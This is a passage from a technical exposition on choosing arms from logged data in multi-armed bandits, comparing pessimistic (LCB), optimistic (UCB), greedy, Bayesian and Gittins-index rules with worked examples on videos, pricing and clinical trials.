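Xiao and colleagues then propose a standard that does distinguish the rules. They divide a rule's expected loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's mean when you already know which arm is best. A rule does well if its loss is small wherever that estimate would be accurate. LCB keeps the ratio below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of records. The ratio can grow without limit for UCB and greedy. The example that proves this resembles the two-armed bandit of Chen and colleagues, except that the arm with a single record is worse by only 0.1. As the best arm gains records, the difficulty of the estimate shrinks towards zero, but greedy still loses about 0.05 on average and UCB loses at least that much.

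The criterion fits LCB very closely. Xiao and colleagues show that the difficulty of the estimate is a constant times 1/√m_best, where m_best is the number of records of the best arm. LCB's guarantee is also proportional to 1/√m_best, up to the logarithm, so dividing it by the difficulty leaves only a constant and the logarithm. They say they got the idea for the criterion from this guarantee, and they describe the result as a characterization of pessimism.

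The criterion would select UCB if it instead divided the loss by the difficulty of estimating the mean of the least recorded inferior arm. UCB would meet this version because it loses at most twice the largest confidence radius among the inferior arms. LCB would fail it when the best arm has one record and an inferior arm has thousands.

The mathematics alone can't justify preferring the original criterion, but the way people choose actions gives a plausible reason. People who keep logs usually try to choose well, so logs with a long record on a good arm are more common than logs with long records on every bad arm. Chen and colleagues say something similar about their own example, in which LCB succeeds partly because it relies on the preference shown in the data. The criterion therefore justifies LCB for users who trust that preference.

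### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would express such beliefs about the arms as a prior, a probability distribution over the true means, and update it with the log to get a posterior. The expected reward from playing an arm once is its posterior mean, so the best single decision on average is to play the arm with the highest posterior mean, however widely the posterior spreads around it. A penalty or bonus for uncertainty either leaves the choice unchanged or lowers the expected reward.

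With a normal prior and normal noise, the posterior mean of arm i is

(m_i a_i + kp) / (m_i + k),

where a_i is its observed average, p is the prior mean and k is the number of records that the prior is worth, equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. This is the kind of adjustment that Smith and Winkler propose. Applied to the company's log as an approximation, with k = 10, the formula gives these posterior means:

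| Prior mean | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.357 | Arm 1, like LCB |
| 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.643 | 0.500 | Arm 2, like greedy |
| 0.9 | 0.607 | 0.757 | 0.786 | Arm 3, like UCB |

The choice is arm 1 if the prior mean is below about 0.33 and arm 3 if it is above about 0.83. So the same calculation can look pessimistic or optimistic, depending on what the company expected of a new video.

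The prior can differ between arms. If the marketing department showed the third video only four times because test viewers disliked it, the low count is evidence that the video is worse, so its prior should be lower. Someone who sets priors this way will often choose the same arm as LCB, even without any special aversion to uncertainty.

Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, use the greedy rule on posterior means for this reason. They measure average performance over many problems drawn from the prior, and note that the choice between greedy and pessimistic rules depends on the measure. In the simplest version of their model, an arm with no records keeps its prior. They improve on this by assuming that the arms share hidden features, so that records of one arm also inform the estimates of others. *On-Policy and Off-Policy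 Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) finds in simulations that the greedy rule does better than the pessimistic one on average over problems drawn from the prior. This follows from theory whenever the learner's prior is the one that generates the problems. Performance can be poor when the prior is wrong, which Guggenberger and Huang give as a reason for using worst-case regret instead.

LCB can do badly even when regret is measured in a way that accounts for risk, rather than as an average. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) uses the level of regret that a choice exceeds with probability at most δ under the posterior. Suppose the mean of one arm is known to be exactly 0, while each of the others has a posterior mean slightly less than β standard deviations above 0, where β is the size of LCB's penalty. LCB picks the certain arm.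 The larger β is, the better the rejected arms are, so LCB's regret grows with β, while the regret from choosing one of the other arms stays below a limit that does not depend on β.

How serious this is depends on the penalty. In the bounds of Petrik and colleagues, LCB is worse than greedy only when β exceeds a threshold. But FlatOPO, an existing LCB algorithm they test, has a β of 7.6 for five separate arms at δ = 0.1, so it can reject an arm that is almost certainly better. In their simulations greedy beat FlatOPO, and no value of β that they tried made FlatOPO better than greedy. Their own algorithm, which can choose at random among several arms, did best overall. Randomizing hedges against high regret, much as Guggenberger and Huang's rule for an unrecorded arm does.

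Petrik and colleagues accept that LCB is the right approach when the goal is instead to maximize the reward one can count on with a given confidence. In their example, the known arm carries no risk of an unexpectedly low reward, but choosing it means a high chance of missing a better arm. Missing a better arm adds to regret but does not lower the reward one can count on.

### Ambiguity aversion and guarantees

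Some people care about guaranteed reward for its own sake. Many would rather bet on a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. They prefer the first urn whether red or black wins, which no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) describe the Bayesian method of averaging over the posterior as ambiguity-neutral.

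Xiao and colleagues cite a 1989 theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler as a possible foundation for pessimism. Its two distinctive axioms are uncertainty aversion and certainty independence. Uncertainty aversion means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Certainty independence means that mixing both options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these and some standard axioms behaves as if they held a set of probability distributions and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. If the set consists of all means within the confidence bounds, an arm's lowest expected reward is its lower confidence bound, so ranking arms this way gives the LCB rule.

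The theorem allows LCB but doesn't require it, because a set with only one distribution also satisfies the axioms and gives the ordinary Bayesian choice. The axioms also don't require the set to match a 95 percent confidence region or to shrink as 1/√m_i. People who find the axioms reasonable still have to decide how much ambiguity they see in the log.

A more practical argument for LCB is that it gives an analyst a result to promise others. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) recommends choosing the policy with the highest lower bound and reporting that bound as the welfare the policy will reach with the stated confidence. The video company could promise its advertiser an average score of at least 0.528 for the first video, but only 0.414 for the second, although the second has the higher average. *Certified Decisions* (2025) generalizes this by showing that minimizing the worst loss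 over a confidence set gives both a decision and a valid limit on its loss. It also shows that for any reasonable decision with such a limit, some confidence set gives a decision and limit that are at least as good. These limits are useful to an ambiguity-averse manager who has to accept or reject an analyst's recommendation.

The other practical argument is that a change should not make things worse than current practice, which is also why Sentenac and colleagues measure regret against the logging policy. *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (2024) considers a firm that wants to limit the probability of adopting a harmful policy. The firm can do this by computing a lower confidence bound on the gain and adopting the policy only if the bound is above zero. LCB gives similar protection when current practice is the arm with the longest record, but none when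 current practice began last week and has four records.

The same caution that protects against worse videos also makes LCB reject better ones. Suppose viewers either watch a video to the end or skip it at once, the current video has a true mean of 0.60 and 400 records, and a challenger has 25 records. With the company's radii, if the challenger's true mean is 0.50, LCB switches to it about 0.1 percent of the time and greedy about 17 percent. If its true mean is 0.70, LCB keeps the current video about 89 percent of the time and greedy about 15 percent. Even with 100 records on the better challenger, LCB would fail to switch to it about 29 percent of the time. If a loss of 0.10 is as bad as a missed gain of 0.10, and the challenger is as likely to be better as worse, greedy is clearly the better rule here. LCB makes sense for a company that considers the loss much worse than the missed gain,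 or that has good reason to expect most challengers to be worse.

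## Starting an upper confidence bound rule from logged data

A company with one slot to fill can't correct a wrong choice. If it has thousands of slots, it can show a video it is unsure about a few hundred times and drop it if viewers skip it. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule works this way. Logged data can shorten the trial period, because an old record narrows a confidence interval as much as a new one if both come from the same distribution.

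### Adding old records to new ones

At the start of each round, UCB has m_i logged records of arm i and n_i results from its own plays of that arm. It averages all of them to get a_i, and gives the arm the upper bound

a_i + √( log(K/δ) / (2(m_i + n_i)) ).

The rule then plays the arm with the highest bound and adds the result to that arm's records. The log affects only the starting values. An arm with 400 logged records starts as if the rule had already played it 400 times.

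Sentenac and colleagues give a short proof of how much exploration this saves. Write Δ_i for the gap of arm i, which is μ* − μ_i, and ε_i for its current radius. If the confidence bounds hold and UCB plays an inferior arm i, then

μ* ≤ upper bound of the best arm ≤ upper bound of arm i ≤ μ_i + 2ε_i.

The second step holds because UCB chose arm i, and the third because a_i is at most one radius above μ_i. So ε_i must be at least Δ_i/2. Putting in the formula for the radius gives

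m_i + n_i ≤ 2 log(K/δ) / Δ_i².

UCB stops playing arm i once its logged and new records together exceed about 2 log(K/δ)/Δ_i². If the log has m_i records of the arm, UCB therefore plays it at most about 2 log(K/δ)/Δ_i² − m_i times, and never if m_i alone exceeds the limit. Each play adds Δ_i to the regret against the best arm, so multiplying each arm's maximum number of new plays by Δ_i and summing over the arms bounds the regret. With δ = 1/T², the probability that any bound used in the proof fails during the T rounds is at most 2/T.

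Suppose a company has 10,000 slots to fill and three videos, A, B and C, with true means of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.40. Its log has 1,000 records each of A and B, and none of C. At δ = 1/T², the limit for a gap of 0.20 is 976 records. B already has more than that, so UCB never shows it. C has none, so UCB may show it up to 976 times, for a total regret of up to 195.

UCB would typically show C only about 185 times. The limit of 976 allows for the case where C's average is a full radius too high and A's upper bound is no higher than A's true mean. Usually both averages are close to the true means, so A's upper bound is somewhat above A's true mean. More records of A would shrink that gap. With a million of them, C's upper bound would have to fall further to drop below A's, and UCB would show C about 237 times.

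UCB thus benefits from a different kind of log than LCB, whose guarantee depends on the records of the best arm. *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hou, Zhong and Tan, 2026) studies a learner that can test arms before regret starts to count, as engineers do when they test a robot's control programs in a laboratory. Someone who already knew the true means would use these tests on the worst arm first, then on the second worst, and so on. Each record of arm i reduces later regret by about Δ_i until the arm has enough records. Nearly all the records in an expert's log are of the best arm, and those records do not reduce UCB's regret.

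### How many records are enough

Without a log, UCB's regret on a given problem grows in proportion to log T. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) showed in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with History* that a logarithmic amount of logged data can make it constant. This amount is enough because the limit above, with δ = 1/T², equals (2 log K + 4 log T)/Δ_i², so a much longer horizon requires only a slightly longer log. In the example, going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises the number of records needed from 976 to 1,437. But every inferior arm needs its own records, and if even one has few or none, regret again grows logarithmically.

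*Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (2025) reports this effect in simulations where the learner chooses several arms at once. A warm-started UCB rule had lower regret than the same rule without a log at all three log sizes tested (10, 50 and 200), and with the log of 200 its regret stopped growing. The warm-started rule also beat a pessimistic rule that chose one action from the log and kept it, especially when the log was small.

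A log of fixed size cannot keep regret constant forever, because the number of records needed eventually exceeds any fixed number as T grows. Hou and colleagues point out that a fixed amount of logged data therefore does not change the rate at which regret grows. For long horizons, they also give a more exact requirement than the one from Hoeffding's inequality. Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem needs, on average, about log T / D_i records of arm i, counting old and new together. D_i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of arm i's rewards from the best arm's, which measures how easy it is to distinguish the two distributions from data. For rewards of 0 or 1 with success rates of 0.40 and 0.60, D_i is 0.081, which gives 114 records at T = 10,000. Hou and colleagues propose an algorithm, KLUCB-H, that matches this requirement for 0-or-1 rewards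 as T grows, whatever log it starts from.

In pricing, extra records can make no difference at first, then help a lot, then stop helping. Bu, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Online Pricing with Offline Data*, consider a seller who sets a price in each of T periods. Expected demand is an unknown linear function of the price. The log holds n past sales records, all at one old price, which differs from the best price by d. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable regret is √T until n reaches √T/d². It then falls as T/(nd²) until n reaches T, and stays at 1/d² after that. Bu and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. With T = 10,000 and d = 0.5, the first 400 records don't improve the rate, the next 9,600 lower it from 100 to 4, and further records at the same price don't change it.

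The last phase exists because sales at a single price show how much people buy at that price, but not how demand responds when the price changes. The seller has to learn this from new sales at other prices. This loses little revenue if the old price was far from the best one, because a nearly optimal price is then far enough from the old one to be informative. If the old price was almost right, any informative change loses revenue. For d below about T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 in the example, no number of records at the old price improves on the √T rate. A log with varied prices also shows how demand responds, so with enough records regret falls in proportion to 1/n.

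A log at one price helps the seller because all prices lie on the same demand line. Separate arms aren't connected this way, so the company can't learn anything about C from records of B. Sentenac and colleagues note that the best achievable regret in a bandit shows a comparable phase transition only if the log is balanced across the arms.

### A limit for every algorithm

The bound on UCB's plays depends on the gaps, which the company doesn't know. Sentenac and colleagues also give a worst-case limit that depends only on the horizon and the number of records per arm. For every algorithm there is a set of reward distributions on which its expected regret against the best arm is at least

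(T/31) √( max_J |J| / (T − 1 + M_J) ),

where J ranges over all sets of arms, |J| is the number of arms in the set, and M_J is the number of logged records on them.

The reciprocal of the fraction, (T − 1 + M_J)/|J|, is the average number of records per arm in J if the learner spends its first T − 1 rounds entirely on those arms, so at least one of them has no more records than that. The lowest such average over all sets J is the highest level to which T − 1 rounds can raise every arm's count. A learner reaches this level by always playing the arm with the fewest records. An arm with n records can be better than the others by about 1/√n without the learner being able to tell, and a learner that misses it loses about that much reward in every round.

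The video company's original log has 400, 25 and 4 records for its three videos. Showing the third video for 21 rounds would bring it to 25 records, the same as the second. Another 750 rounds, split evenly between those two, would bring both to 400, the same as the first. So the third video alone determines the limit up to T = 22, the second and third together determine it up to T = 772, and all three determine it after that.

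At T = 1, the limit is 1/31 times 1/√m_min, where m_min is the smallest record count. Xiao and colleagues found the same 1/√m_min rate for a single decision. If some arm has no records, the formula divides by zero at T = 1 and doesn't apply. When T is much larger than the number of records in the log, the limit is about √(KT)/31, which no longer depends on the log.

UCB matches this limit at every horizon, up to constants and logarithms. With δ = 1/T², its worst-case regret is at most

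max_J [ 2T √( 2|J| log(K/δ) / (T + M_J) ) + |J| ] + 2.

However, the constants and logarithms in this formula are large. For the company's counts and T = 1,000, it gives about 505, while the lower limit is 1.5. The theorem is useful for comparing how regret depends on the logged data and the horizon, but of little use for estimating how much the company will lose. It also measures regret only against the best arm, and UCB can lose a lot relative to the logging policy in early rounds.

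### Logs from a different distribution

A company launching a product in Singapore may have past sales data from the United States. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, use this example to ask when such data help. Ideally, a learner would benefit from the US data if the two markets are alike, and otherwise do as well as plain UCB, which ignores those data. Cheung and Lyu prove that no learner can do both without some outside knowledge of how much the markets may differ.

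The proof uses two situations with identical logs, in which arm 1 looks slightly better than arm 2. The log is accurate in the first situation, but arm 2 is now slightly better in the second. A learner that trusts the log rarely plays arm 2, which reduces its regret in the first situation. But only new results from arm 2 could show which situation it is in, so it also rarely plays arm 2 in the second and loses a little in most rounds. A longer log doesn't help, since it would be the same in both. If the gap in the first situation is T^(−1/4), a learner that improves on UCB's rate there by a power of T has regret of at least order T^(3/4) in the second, while UCB's worst-case regret is only about √T. At a million rounds, these rates are about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

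Cheung and Lyu use outside knowledge in the form of a number V_i for each arm, which is at least as large as the difference between the arm's old and new means. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, plays each arm once, then computes two upper bounds for each arm in every round. One is the ordinary bound from new results alone. The other uses old and new records together and adds V_i m_i/(m_i + n_i) to the usual radius, because the shift affects only the old records' share of the average. MIN-UCB takes the smaller of the two bounds for each arm and plays the arm for which it is highest.

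Suppose the video company enters a new country. One video has 400 old records with an average of 0.60 and 25 new ones with an average of 0.50. With the radius for K = 3 and δ = 0.05, the bound from new results is 0.786. If the company knows that the two countries' means differ by at most 0.05 (V_i = 0.05), the combined bound is 0.711, so MIN-UCB uses the log. If V_i is 0.30, the combined bound is 0.946 and MIN-UCB does not use the log. It stops using the log when V_i rises above 0.13. New results can also make the log redundant, even when V_i is 0.05. After 1,000 new showings with an average of 0.55, the bound from new results is 0.595, which is below the combined bound of 0.617.

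Taking the smaller number is safe because both are valid upper bounds on the arm's new mean. A smaller upper bound on an inferior arm means less exploration of it. In Cheung and Lyu's regret bound, each old record of an inferior arm counts as (1 − ω_i/Δ_i)² new ones, where ω_i is V_i plus the arm's old mean minus its new mean. If ω_i is at least as large as the gap Δ_i, old records count as zero new ones. The table shows this for a gap of 0.20.

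| V_i | Old mean minus new mean | New records that one old record is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

A log that understates an inferior arm's current reward can be as useful as an accurate one, because it helps the learner rule out that arm. Cheung and Lyu also prove a lower bound on regret with nearly the same saving, so a better algorithm could not gain much more from the log.

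The weak point of MIN-UCB is the choice of V_i. Suppose the company has 10,000 old records of a video with an average of 0.40 and sets V_i to 0.05, but viewers in the new country would watch 80 percent of it on average. The combined bound is about 0.46. If another video scores 0.60, MIN-UCB will not show this better video again after the first round. The bound from new results can't correct the mistake, because the algorithm uses the smaller of the two bounds. The impossibility result also means the learner can't safely tune V_i from its new results and still expect to beat plain UCB. Cheung and Lyu point to other work that estimates such limits by cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting it, but the accuracy of these estimates depends on the quality of the data used.

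Cheung and Lyu find that the log lowers worst-case regret by more than a constant or logarithmic factor only if the largest V_i is well below √(K/T). For three arms, this threshold falls from 0.17 at 100 rounds to 0.017 at 10,000. Over many rounds, a learner collects enough data of its own that a log from a roughly similar market adds little. If every V_i is zero, their worst-case bound has the same form as that of Sentenac and colleagues, up to constants.

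Cheung and Lyu simulated four arms with normal noise, running each algorithm 100 times per setting, and their results are consistent with this analysis. When V_i was small, MIN-UCB did better than plain UCB, and its advantage grew with the size of the log. When V_i was large, MIN-UCB did about as well as plain UCB, while a rule that always used the combined bound did worse.

Thompson sampling draws a random plausible mean for each arm from its posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. Taking the smaller of two values is risky here, because a single draw can be too low and the smaller of two draws is too low more often, so the learner might neglect the best arm. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the median of three numbers: a draw based on new results, a draw based on all records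 and raised to allow for the shift, and the average of the new results. If the log is badly misleading, the second number tends to be an outlier, and the median then depends mainly on the new results.

Their regret bound also improves with the number of old records of the best arm, which they describe as an advantage over UCB. But these records reduce a term that arises because Thompson sampling can draw too low a value for the best arm, and UCB's bound has no such term. The experiments are better evidence for the method. Its regret was much lower than that of the UCB algorithms in every setting they tested, and the difference grew when more of the log came from the best arm.

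### Logs with a different kind of feedback

The log may also record something other than rewards. For example, the company may have shown test viewers two videos at a time and noted which one they preferred, but now measure how much of a single video people watch. Or it may have logged how much people watched and now want to learn from comparisons. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner chooses pairs of options and observes only which one wins.

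*Learning Across the Gap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one algorithm that uses logged rewards to speed up a dueling bandit and another that uses logged preferences to speed up an ordinary bandit. He and colleagues also allow for a shift between old and new data. They prove regret bounds that match or improve on existing ones, and both algorithms beat the baselines on synthetic and real data. Li, Chen and colleagues place this work among the methods that follow MIN-UCB in taking the smaller of two bounds.

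Average logged rewards of 0.60 and 0.40 show which video is better and by how much. If a log shows only that 70 percent of viewers prefer video A to video B, the videos' mean rewards could be 0.90 and 0.70, or 0.40 and 0.20. The learner can rank the videos from preferences alone, but to combine preferences with measured rewards, it needs a model of how differences in reward translate into preferences. If that model is wrong, more records will not correct the error.

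Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, study a learner that gets both rewards and comparisons between arms in every round. Their lower bound suggests that, for each inferior arm, an efficient algorithm need only incur the smaller of the regret from ruling it out with rewards and the regret from ruling it out with comparisons. Comparisons could therefore be valuable for some arms and add nothing for others.

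### Logs collected by an adaptive rule

The proofs for warm-started UCB don't cover data from a marketing department that drops videos after a bad start. Dropping them this way tends to make the videos' averages too low. To see how large this bias can be, suppose half of all viewers watch a video to the end and half skip it. The department shows it once, then a second time only if the first viewer watched it.

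| Log | Probability | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 1/2 | 0 |
| Watched, then skipped | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Watched twice | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected average is 0.375, although the true mean is 0.5. Pooling the results of many such videos would remove the bias, because the expected number of complete viewings, 0.75, is half the expected number of showings, 1.5. But a learner that compares videos has to use a separate average for each one.

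Such a bias can keep UCB from choosing a good arm that was unlucky early on. A wider radius restores the guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each fixed number of a video's rewards, so a union bound over all counts from 1 to m covers every point at which the department might have stopped. This replaces K with Km inside the logarithm. For the company's 429 records, it widens every radius by 57 percent at δ = 0.05, but by only 14 percent at the much smaller δ that UCB would use for 10,000 rounds.

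UCB biases its own data in the same way, because it stops playing arms that do badly. Its proof accounts for this bias with a union bound over rounds. If the log comes from an earlier run of UCB on the same arms, a warm-started learner continues that run.

A wider radius doesn't help if the logging rule recorded unrepresentative cases. Sentenac and colleagues showed this with data from Avazu, a mobile advertising company. They trained a model to predict clicks, then used it 30,000 times to choose the most promising of ten advertisements. They trained six new models on most of the resulting log and compared the prediction errors of all seven on the rest. The new models had errors between 0.566 and 0.579, and the old one had an error of 0.666. On a uniform sample of advertisements, the old model's error was 0.394 and the new models' errors were between 0.640 and 1.063, so the old model was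 better than all six new ones even though it had looked worst on the log.

The optimizer's curse probably explains part of this. The old model chose the advertisements with its highest predictions, which were often too high, so it looked worse on its own log than it would have on a fair sample. A longer log of the same kind would have the same problem. The company would need either a limit on the shift, as in MIN-UCB, or new results from trying the models on real users.

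## How the better rule changes with the horizon

The value of trying an uncertain arm depends on how many rounds remain in which to use the result. In a small example that can be calculated exactly, the learner knows that one arm has a mean reward of 0.6. The other arm gives a reward of 1 (a success) or 0 (a failure), and the learner starts with a uniform prior on its success rate, treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the posterior mean of the unknown arm is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). It starts at 1/2, then moves to 2/3 after one success or 1/3 after one failure.

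With two rounds to play, the known arm brings in 1.2. If the learner tries the unknown arm first, it stays after a success and switches after a failure, which gives

0.5 + ½ · 2/3 + ½ · 0.6 = 1.133.

With three rounds, suppose the learner tries the unknown arm first. If it succeeds, the learner plays it again. A second success raises its mean to 3/4, and the learner stays with it; otherwise the learner switches to the known arm. The last two rounds are then worth 2/3 + 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 0.6 = 1.367. If the first try fails, the learner plays the known arm twice for 1.2. Trying the unknown arm first is therefore worth 0.5 + ½ · 1.367 + ½ · 1.2 = 1.783, just below the 1.8 from playing the known arm in all three rounds.

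Suppose there are four rounds and the learner tries the unknown arm first. If it succeeds twice, the expected reward from the last two rounds is 3/4 + 3/4 · 4/5 + 1/4 · 3/5 = 1.5. If it succeeds and then fails, the learner switches to the known arm and expects 1.2 from those rounds. The expected reward from the three rounds after a first success is therefore 2/3 + 2/3 · 1.5 + 1/3 · 1.2 = 2.067. After a first failure, the known arm gives 1.8 over three rounds. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ · 2.067 + ½ · 1.8 = 2.433, compared with 2.4 from using the known arm throughout.

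| Rounds | Known arm throughout | Unknown arm first | Cost of the first trial | Later gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | 0.100 | 0.133 |

The first trial always lowers that round's expected reward by 0.1, but the later gain from it grows with the horizon. Someone who knew the success rate in advance would earn 0.68 per round on average, so over a long horizon the gain from learning approaches 0.08 per round.

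### The price of an uncertain arm

Such calculations compare each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one, as Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index*. The finite-horizon Gittins index of an arm is the sure payment per round that would make the learner indifferent between trying the arm and never playing it. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) interprets it as the price worth paying per play for an arm that the learner may play at most r times. For the unknown arm in the example, the index is 0.500 with one round left, 0.556 with two, 0.591 with three and 0.616 with four, so it first exceeds 0.6 when four rounds are left. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give 0.811 for 40 rounds and 0.856 for 80.

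When only one arm is unknown, the best strategy is to play it while its index exceeds the known arm's mean, then switch permanently to the known arm. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, credits this result to a 1956 paper by Bradt and colleagues. With several unknown arms and a fixed number of rounds, playing the arm with the highest index is no longer exactly optimal, but it came very close in simulations with two arms and up to 70 rounds in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) shows that computers can find exact solutions to much larger problems than researchers commonly believe.

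The index can reverse a choice as the end approaches, even if the records stay the same. Suppose treatment A has cured one of three patients and treatment B five of ten. With uniform priors, their posterior means are 0.4 and 0.5. The tables of Villar and colleagues give these indices:

| Patients left | Treatment A | Treatment B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.655 | 0.638 | A |
| 40 | 0.607 | 0.608 | B, narrowly |
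| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | B |

Lattimore compares this with a confidence bound. With standard normal noise and a flat prior, the index of an arm with n records is its average plus c/√n, the form that Xiao and colleagues use for their family of rules. Here c depends on the number of rounds left. It is at most about 3.4 with 10,000 rounds left and 2.2 with 100, and it is zero in the last round. The usual UCB bonus has no such decline, and it grows over time for an arm that the learner isn't playing.

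The index is never below the posterior mean, so a shrinking horizon makes an optimistic learner greedy but not pessimistic. Preferring LCB for a short horizon requires another reason, such as wanting to do no worse than the logging policy.

Too much optimism reduced the number of successes in a simulated clinical trial by Villar and colleagues, with 148 patients and two treatments that succeed 30 and 50 percent of the time. Assigning patients at random gave 59.2 successes on average, and the highest possible average was 74. UCB reached 66.0, the greedy rule on posterior means 67.8 and the finite-horizon index 70.7. The greedy rule's results varied much more from trial to trial than UCB's, because it sometimes settled on the worse treatment. The index rule gave so few patients the worse treatment that the chance of detecting a significant difference was only 28 percent, compared with 81 percent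 under random assignment. If doctors will use the results to treat later patients, the real horizon is longer than 148.

### LCB repeats its first choice

Sentenac and colleagues compare LCB and UCB over the whole range of horizons. Both rules update their averages and radii after every round, but this version of LCB uses the highest lower bound each arm has had so far. This is valid because a number below the true mean stays below it.

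It also means that, barring ties, LCB plays the same arm in all T rounds. The arm it picks first has the highest lower bound, and playing that arm can only raise its bound, while the bounds of the other arms don't change. LCB's regret is then T times the loss from its first choice. If lower bounds could fall, LCB might switch from an arm that did worse than expected to another with a good record. It would still avoid an arm with no data, whose lower bound is at the bottom of the range and can rise only if the learner plays it.

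So LCB can lose a fixed amount in every round. A shortfall of 0.20 per round against the best arm adds up to 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. Having records of the best arm reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Sentenac and colleagues consider a best arm with n records, normal noise and a mean of 0.5 + 1/√n, alongside an arm with many records that always gives a reward of exactly 0.5. The best arm's average falls below 0.5 about 16 percent of the time. LCB then picks the other arm and stays with it, even though it could have tested the best arm in any of thousands of rounds.

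In the worst case, LCB's expected regret against the best arm is therefore at least about 0.15T/√m_min, where m_min is the smallest number of records of any arm. It is at most T√(2 log(K/δ)/m_min), plus a small term for the chance that the confidence bounds fail. Both limits grow in proportion to T, whereas UCB's worst-case regret eventually grows only like √(KT), by the earlier bound for a warm-started learner.

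A similar failure can occur when many people choose in turn and each sees the earlier results. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies this setting when each person picks the arm with the highest estimated reward, where the estimate can be any value in the arm's confidence interval. This includes greedy and pessimistic choosers. With some probability, nobody chooses the good arm again after an unlucky start.

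### Why LCB stays close to the logging policy

LCB has a much better guarantee against the logging policy. With high probability, its loss per round is at most

β = ( (√m_1 + … + √m_K) / m ) · √( 2 log(K/δ) ).

The proof by Sentenac and colleagues depends on the fact that a maximum is at least as large as an average. Write low_i for the lower bound of arm i at the start, and let L be the arm that LCB picks. If the confidence bounds hold, then

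μ_L ≥ low_L

≥ (m_1/m) low_1 + … + (m_K/m) low_K

≥ (m_1/m)(μ_1 − 2ε_1) + … + (m_K/m)(μ_K − 2ε_K)

= μ_0 − β.

The second line holds because LCB picks the highest lower bound, which can't be less than the average of the lower bounds weighted by how often the logging policy played each arm. The third line holds because each observed average is at most one radius below the true mean, and the lower bound is one radius below that. In the last line, the weighted true means add up to μ_0. Each radius contributes 2ε_i m_i/m, which equals √m_i · √(2 log(K/δ))/m, and these terms add up to β. So the regret against the logging policy over T rounds is at most Tβ. Chandak and colleagues use the same step in their proof for linear rewards.

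An arm without records has zero weight in this proof. LCB does not choose such an arm even if it is excellent, but the logging policy never chose it either.

For the video company's log of 400, 25 and 4 records, the square roots add up to 27, and β is 0.18 at δ = 0.05. This bound is loose when LCB picks the first video, because that video's mean is always within 0.07 of μ_0. Suppose the three videos always score 0.30, 0.51 and 0.94. Their lower bounds are then 0.228, 0.224 and 0.225, so LCB shows the first video in every round. LCB's regret per round is 0.64 against the best video but only 0.018 against the logging policy, whose average score is 0.318.

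The value of β depends on how evenly the logging policy spread its choices. Apart from the logarithmic factor, it is 1/√m if all the records come from one arm and √(K/m) if they are spread evenly. For 2,000 records and 20 arms, these values are 0.022 and 0.10. A concentrated log gives LCB the stronger guarantee against the logging policy because nearly all the records help to estimate the one mean that determines μ_0, but the same log may be useless for competing with the best arm.

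### Why UCB explores early

An arm with no records has the highest possible upper bound, so UCB plays it at the first opportunity. If T is 1, UCB gives up the reward from the recorded arms and has no later round in which to use the result. One play is also rarely enough to rule an arm out. With K = 20 and δ = 1/T² for T = 2,000, the confidence radius is still 0.95 after ten plays.

Playing an arm tends to lower its upper bound. Over time, the upper bounds of the arms that UCB plays become nearly equal, and an arm with few records needs many plays before its bound falls to match the others. Sentenac and colleagues use this to construct a bad case for UCB, in which rewards are noiseless and the means are set so that the upper bounds become equal only when UCB has played each arm T/K times.

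Suppose, for example, that 2,000 records all come from one of 20 arms, and the learner will play 2,000 rounds. After 100 new plays of each arm, the recorded arm has a radius of 0.066 and every other arm has a radius of 0.302. If each of the other arms has a mean reward 0.236 lower than the recorded one, all the upper bounds are then equal. UCB therefore spends 1,900 rounds on worse arms and collects about 448 less reward than the logging policy. LCB plays only the recorded arm, so it matches the logging policy. If one of the other arms were much better, UCB would find it, but LCB would never try it.

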